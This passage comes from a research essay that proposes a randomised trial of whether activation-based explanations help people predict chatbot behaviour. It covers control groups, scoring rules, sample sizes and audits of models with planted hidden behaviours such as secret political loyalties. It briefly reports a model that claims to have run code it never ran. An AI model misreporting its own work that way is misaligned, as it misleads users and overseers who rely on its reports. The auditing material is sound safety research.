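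Individual participants reacted very differently. P224, who gave the chatbot the maximum rating for empathy, looked at the updating display but preferred to judge from the replies. P234 had the static chart and used it "to guide ratings". The chatbot's scores then moved strongly towards honesty, but P234 kept rating it as mildly sycophantic. Those ratings were closer to the scores from before the chat than to the average during it, so by the researchers' standard P234 had relied too much on an outdated chart. P146 also had a static chart but noticed that it didn't fit. The chart showed a little empathy, while P146 found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and the later scores matched that impression.

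People can therefore trust a display too much or too little, just as they can a chatbot. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this trust by displaying less sycophancy than it measured, which might lead users to believe false answers. If people find claims about a model's inner workings especially convincing, they would be less likely to question such a display than a promise that the chatbot is honest.

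## A study design that could settle the question

None of the human studies compared an explanation read from a model's activations with an equally long one that an AI wrote without seeing them. Most also lacked an independent standard for judging answers. A randomised trial with four groups could fix both problems. The design proposed below includes estimates that a pilot study would need to correct.

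The trial could test NLA readings, which nobody seems to have tested in a human study. It could use Gemma-3-27B, because researchers have already built an NLA for it.

### Four groups

Everyone would read the same transcripts of conversations with the chatbot. Random assignment would decide what else they saw:

- The no-explanation group sees only the transcript.
- The activation group also sees an NLA reading of the chatbot's activations in that conversation.
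- The commentary group sees an equally long explanation from an AI that read the transcript but had no access to the activations.
- The mismatch group sees an NLA reading of a different conversation.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Activation and no explanation | The reading helps or harms, for whatever reason |
| Activation and commentary | The activations add something that an AI couldn't get from the text |
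| Activation and mismatch | It matters that the reading describes this conversation |
| Mismatch and no explanation | A plausible text changes people's answers or confidence even when it is about something else |

The commentary group has the clearest justification in earlier work. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two verbalisers on questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3, the better verbaliser answered 64% correctly on average. Llama 3 also scored 64% when given the text without the activations. When the verbaliser knew facts that the target model didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge. Without a commentary group, researchers could credit the activations with help that came from an AI's general knowledge.

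The cleanest choice of commentator is a copy of Gemma trained on the same summaries as the verbaliser but given the text as its input, because a much stronger AI might write better explanations simply by being stronger. A hospital or bank deciding what to buy would care more about the best commentator available, so a fifth group could use that one.

Researchers should create the mismatched readings by swapping readings at random between conversations on similar topics, such as the restaurant plan and somebody else's bakery. Denamganaï found that an NLA's reconstructor could pick the right activation out of 40 from its description 95% of the time, so readings contain a lot about their own conversation. If a reading about a historical dynasty appeared beside the restaurant reply, people would see at once that something was wrong. Researchers also shouldn't deliberately pick conversations in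 which the chatbot did the opposite, because that would mislead the mismatch group and make the real readings look better.

AI researchers already use mismatches in this way. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares rebuilt activations with activations from other inputs to find the score that chance alone would give. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered to an AI classifier raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The intervals for the two gains overlap heavily. Without the random highlights for comparison, the whole 10-point gain would have looked like a benefit of the explanation.

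### Changing only the label

In each group that gets an explanation, researchers would tell half the people that the text comes from the chatbot's internal activity and the other half that it is an AI's comment on the conversation. Some of these labels would be false, so the study would need ethical approval and a full debriefing afterwards.

Earlier experiments have varied only what people believe about a system. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* reports two, including one in which people were told about an adaptive difficulty setting that didn't exist. A simple disclaimer may not be enough to remove such effects. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI system even after researchers had told them to expect poor performance. Giving the same text two different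 labels measures the label's effect directly.

Adding the labels does not reduce the statistical power of the main comparisons, since each group still contains both halves. Testing whether the label makes people rely more on real readings than on mismatched ones requires about four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size, because it involves comparing two differences, each based on half-sized groups.

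### Outcomes with an independent answer

Participants would read a conversation, then see an edited version of the user's message and predict what the chatbot will do. The main outcome would be how accurate these predictions are. Researchers would run Gemma 30 times on each edited message and keep only the messages on which it responds the same way in at least 24 runs, so that every question has a clear answer. They would choose the questions without looking at the readings. They would also use a fixed rule for which activation to read, such as the one at the last token before the reply, because picking the most revealing reading by hand would do part of the participant's work.

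Participants would also judge a set of finished answers, some of them wrong. This part could follow *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), in which each participant saw eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems that the AI had answered, four correctly and four incorrectly. The invented clerical records that Bazzani and Mossing collected would also suit the trial, since a participant often can't tell from the text that a record is fake.

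The study should score prediction and error-spotting separately. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues that an explanation can show people where a model switches from one answer to another, but that people also need some knowledge of the task to tell when the model is wrong. For example, if a chatbot explains that it multiplied two numbers, a reader can predict that it will multiply the next pair, but needs to know the correct formula to tell whether multiplying was right.

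Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that standard NLA training makes readings more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. A reading from late in training could therefore raise people's scores on predicting behaviour while lowering their scores on catching errors.

If the trial also covers trait scores, it needs a third standard. Raters would read the chatbot's replies and rate each trait without seeing the scores or the participants' answers. The study of 246 people scored participants against the reading they saw, which can't show whether the reading was right. A single rater would be too noisy, but if any two raters' ratings correlate at 0.5, the average of five raters has a reliability of 5 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.83, where 1 would mean no noise.

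The software should also record time. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word explanation takes 25 seconds to read, which adds more than eight minutes over 20 questions. People without an explanation might do just as well if they spent those minutes rereading the transcript. Comparing against the commentary group largely avoids this problem, because its explanations take just as long to read.

### Planted flaws and clean models

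Finding flaws takes too long to fit in the same session, so specialists would do it in a separate trial. AuditBench, from Sheshadri and colleagues, provides 56 models that have 14 planted behaviours between them, such as secret political loyalties. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it with AI agents and found that tools which surfaced good evidence often didn't help the agents using them. Some agents hardly used the tool, some couldn't tell useful evidence from noise, and some had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. The same could happen to people, so checking that a reading mentions the flaw isn't enough.

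Some of the models given to auditors should have no planted flaw. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models with a hidden flaw and five matching models without it, then tried ten prompting tricks meant to expose the flaws. The clean models showed the bad behaviour about as often as the flawed ones, so an auditor who saw only a flawed model could have "found" its flaw from behaviour that the clean model also shows.

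Because some models would have no planted flaw, false alarms would also count against auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent name ten possible behaviours and counted a success if any was right. In the human trial, auditors would estimate the probability that a model has a planted flaw, then name only one possible flaw.

Researchers must check that each flaw is present and neither too easy nor too hard to find. Kane and colleagues screened AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B for how clearly they showed their planted behaviours, and used only seven. An agent that could only chat with the larger AuditBench models found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts, which leaves almost no room for an explanation to improve the result. It found the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

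Natural flaws could supplement the planted ones. Kane and colleagues used two that earlier researchers had documented. Gemma-3-27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, while two comparable models don't. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran.

### Scoring confidence

Participants would answer the prediction questions with a probability instead of yes or no. Researchers can score these probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the same squared error used in the example of the woman rating her chatbot's answers.

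Suppose a participant says there is an 80% chance that the chatbot will go along with a plan to open a bakery. If it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it objects, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, so a wrong prediction scores worse the more confident the participant was.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If the participant actually believes the chance is 70%, the possible reports compare like this:

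| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

Participants get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the errors weren't squared, they would do best to claim certainty, and the scoring itself would make them look overconfident.

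Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that participants need to know the scoring rule and have enough information about how often each outcome occurs. Otherwise, a poor score may only mean that they guessed wrong about the task. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI predictions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. In this trial, participants would learn that the chatbot goes along with, say, 60% of the plans and that half the finished answers are wrong. They would also earn a bonus that falls as their Brier score rises.

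### How many people?

In Hong and Roth's study, people predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations. A rise of five points, to 66.4%, seems a reasonable target, because few people would read a paragraph about every reply for much less. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If every judgement were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

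(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.614 × 0.386 + 0.664 × 0.336) ÷ 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.460 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,440

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much right and wrong answers vary by luck.

Predictions from the same person aren't independent, though. If each person makes 20 predictions and the correlation between any two of them is 0.05, the required number of predictions grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs 1,440 × 1.95 ÷ 20, or about 140 people.

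| Rise to detect | Independent judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | 34 |
| 5 points | 1,440 | 140 |
| 2 points | 9,200 | 900 |

A two-point rise, which is what Hong and Roth observed with 28 people, would take about 3,600 people across the four groups.

Even 140 participants per group is too few if the activation group has to beat all three of the others. If its true advantage over each is five points, each comparison has an 80% chance of succeeding, but the chance that all three succeed is only about 61%.

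It is safer to give each person only one of the four kinds of explanation, because someone who noticed that a few readings belonged to other conversations might distrust the real ones too. Letting everyone try all four would need fewer people. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that differences in general ability do not affect the comparison in that design.

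### The questions are a sample too

These calculations account for random variation in who takes part, but not in which questions are chosen. An explanation might help a lot with questions about flattery and not at all with questions about code, so a different set of questions would give a different average. Hong and Roth's results varied by type of question, although much of that variation could be noise.

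Judd and colleagues warn that psychologists often average over the words or faces in an experiment and then analyse only the differences between people. This makes chance results look significant far too often, and they think it has contributed to many failed replications. A mixed model corrects the problem by estimating how much the effect varies between people and between questions, and widening the margin of error to allow for both.

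Suppose the explanation's true benefit varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points, a guess that a pilot should replace. With 20 questions, the choice of questions alone gives the estimated average benefit a standard error of 15 ÷ √20 = 3.4 points. Detecting a five-point rise with 80% power requires a standard error of about 1.8 points. Adding participants can't make up the difference, since even a million would give only about a 32% chance of detecting the rise.

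With 400 questions, the same calculation gives 15 ÷ √400 = 0.75 points. Each person answers a random 20 of them, so with 250 people per group, each question gets about 12 answers from each group. Combining both sources of error gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. The trial would then have a 90% chance of detecting a five-point advantage in any given comparison, and about a 78% chance of detecting it in all three.

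That makes 1,000 participants. If each spent an hour on the study, including training and the error-spotting task, and earned $12, their pay would total $12,000 before fees and bonuses, which most research groups can afford.

The specialists' trial would have to look for larger effects. In AuditBench, the best tool raised the AI agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58%. By the same formula, detecting a rise of that size would take about 73 independent audits per group. If each auditor examined three flawed models as well as some clean ones, each group would need at least 25 specialists. Recruiting 50 for just the activation and commentary groups might be feasible, but recruiting 100 for all four would be hard.

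### How much could an explanation add?

A trial can also fail because its questions leave an explanation nothing to contribute. Guo and colleagues offer a way to check this beforehand. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how often each outcome follows from each piece of information, and they calculate how well that decision-maker would do. They then estimate three quantities:

- The theoretic value is the ideal decision-maker's score with all the information about each case, minus their score when they know only how common each outcome is.
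- The human-complementary value is the part of the ideal score that people's own unaided answers don't already supply.
- The behavioural value is the improvement in real people's scores when they receive the explanation.

Suppose the restaurant chatbot goes along with 60 of 100 plans (all the figures are invented). Someone who knows only this should always predict that it will go along, and will be right 60% of the time. Suppose also that half the messages contain a leading question, and that the chatbot goes along with 45 of those 50 plans but only 15 of the other 50. The ideal decision-maker predicts that it will go along only when the message contains a leading question, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right, so the theoretic value is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points.

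In a pilot, people without explanations get 64 right, and the ideal decision-maker can't beat that score using only their answers. The human-complementary value is therefore 80 − 64 = 16 points. If an explanation raises people's score to 68, its behavioural value is 4 points, a quarter of what was available. If the pilot group had scored 79, an explanation could have added at most 1 point, and the trial would hardly be worth running on those questions.

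Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the model's prediction gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, so they never benefit from it. The same reasoning applies to activations, since the model computes them from the text. But no person could do the model's calculations in their head, so a reading can still help by making that information available to them.

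The method needs a shortcut when the information is text. Every conversation is different, so an ideal decision-maker who remembered each one would appear perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar texts and treat each group as a single piece of information. People in the trial would read the full transcripts, which may contain useful details that the grouping discards, so they could exceed the estimated maximum. The estimate would serve as a guide to which questions are worth asking.

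Guo and colleagues applied the method to a small interpretability audit. They trained one model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. The task was to decide whether a model was the one trained on toxic comments, given an input, the model's output and descriptions of its one to five most important SAE features. The theoretic value of the descriptions rose with the number of features up to three, then levelled off. With three features, the descriptions contained nearly everything the ideal decision-maker could use.

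The actual decision-maker, the language model Qwen3-14B standing in for a person, gained much less. Its accuracy did not rise with one or two features, and rose by 2 points with three, 3 with four and 4 with five. The descriptions contained useful information that the model mostly failed to use, which a trial that measured only final accuracy could not have revealed. Qwen3-14B had also written the feature descriptions. The audit demonstrates the method but does not directly measure how people would do.

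The reanalysis of human studies is more informative on that point. In one study, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews without help, which left plenty of room for improvement, and their accuracy rose when they saw explanations. In a second study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little to what people's own answers already reflected, and the change in accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. A pilot without explanations would have let researchers predict this result.

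Researchers should first run the proposed trial's no-explanation condition with perhaps 50 people and replace any questions that almost everyone or almost no one answers correctly. They should not keep only the questions on which NLA readings are known to help. That would test whether people can use a good reading, which is worth knowing, but it would exaggerate how much readings help in general.

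### Lay people, specialists and training

The 1,000 participants in the prediction trial would be ordinary chatbot users. Specialists may use explanations differently, and a small mixed sample can't show whether they do. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested a set of interpretability displays on 18 computer science students, who answered three comprehension questions about each of three pages. Experience with language models correlated with correct answers at 0.30 (p = .23, not significant). With only 18 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience might have mattered a great deal, although the paper suggests that its system helped to close the gap between novices and experienced users.

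A proper comparison on the prediction task would require a few hundred specialists. If researchers can't recruit that many, they should report the 50 auditors' results separately and not draw conclusions about expertise from the contrast.

All participants need practice first, because people who have never seen an NLA reading can't be expected to know that its themes are more reliable than its details. The trial could follow *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), whose participants first predicted demand for bikes, explored the prediction model's explanations and got feedback, then made predictions for a new but comparable set of cases. Each person in the trial could work through ten practice conversations with their group's kind of explanation, and see what the chatbot did after each prediction.

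Some people in the mismatch group would learn from the feedback during practice that their readings are useless, and start to ignore them. That would be the right response, and the trial should allow it. Feedback should stop after practice, though. Hullman and colleagues point out that people keep learning while feedback continues, so their later answers would depend on more than the explanation in front of them.

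### Results for and against

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish the questions in sealed form, along with the NLA version, the rule for choosing readings, the criteria for excluding participants and the full analysis plan. Bazzani and Mossing found that extended training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks, so trying several versions and reporting only the best would inflate the result. The plan should name prediction accuracy as the single main outcome, and the comparison between the activation and commentary groups as the single decisive one.

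| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The activation group predicts better than all three others | People can use information from the activations that the text alone didn't give them |
| The activation and commentary groups do equally well, and better than the other two | A good explanation helps, but it doesn't need the activations |
| All three groups with an explanation do better than the group without one | Having something to read makes people think harder or longer |
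| Confidence rises in all three groups with an explanation, and accuracy in none | Explanations reassure people without informing them |
| The activation group does worse than the group without an explanation | The readings mislead people |

A non-significant difference isn't enough to conclude that the readings don't help. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) handled this well in *Quality Without Usefulness*, a study in which AI judges used written explanations of energy forecasts. They treated effects within roughly five points of zero as too small to matter, and would accept that an explanation made no practical difference only if at least 95% of the probability lay in that range. In their first task, the explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy, but in a comparison with judges who had only the basic data, just 35% of the probability lay in that range. The result was too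 uncertain to show that the explanations made no practical difference.

The proposed trial would have 250 people per group and 400 questions. If the activation and commentary groups scored the same, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +3 points. That would rule out a five-point benefit for this model and this NLA, but not for a better NLA.

Even if readings help on average, wrong ones could make people's answers worse. Before the trial, independent checkers could mark which readings contain a claim that the transcript contradicts. The analysis could then compare people's answers on those conversations with their answers on the rest. For example, if accurate readings raised scores by eight points, wrong ones lowered them by twelve, and one reading in four were wrong, the average score would still rise by three points (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 12 = 3), but users would have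 good reason to want a warning about the wrong readings.
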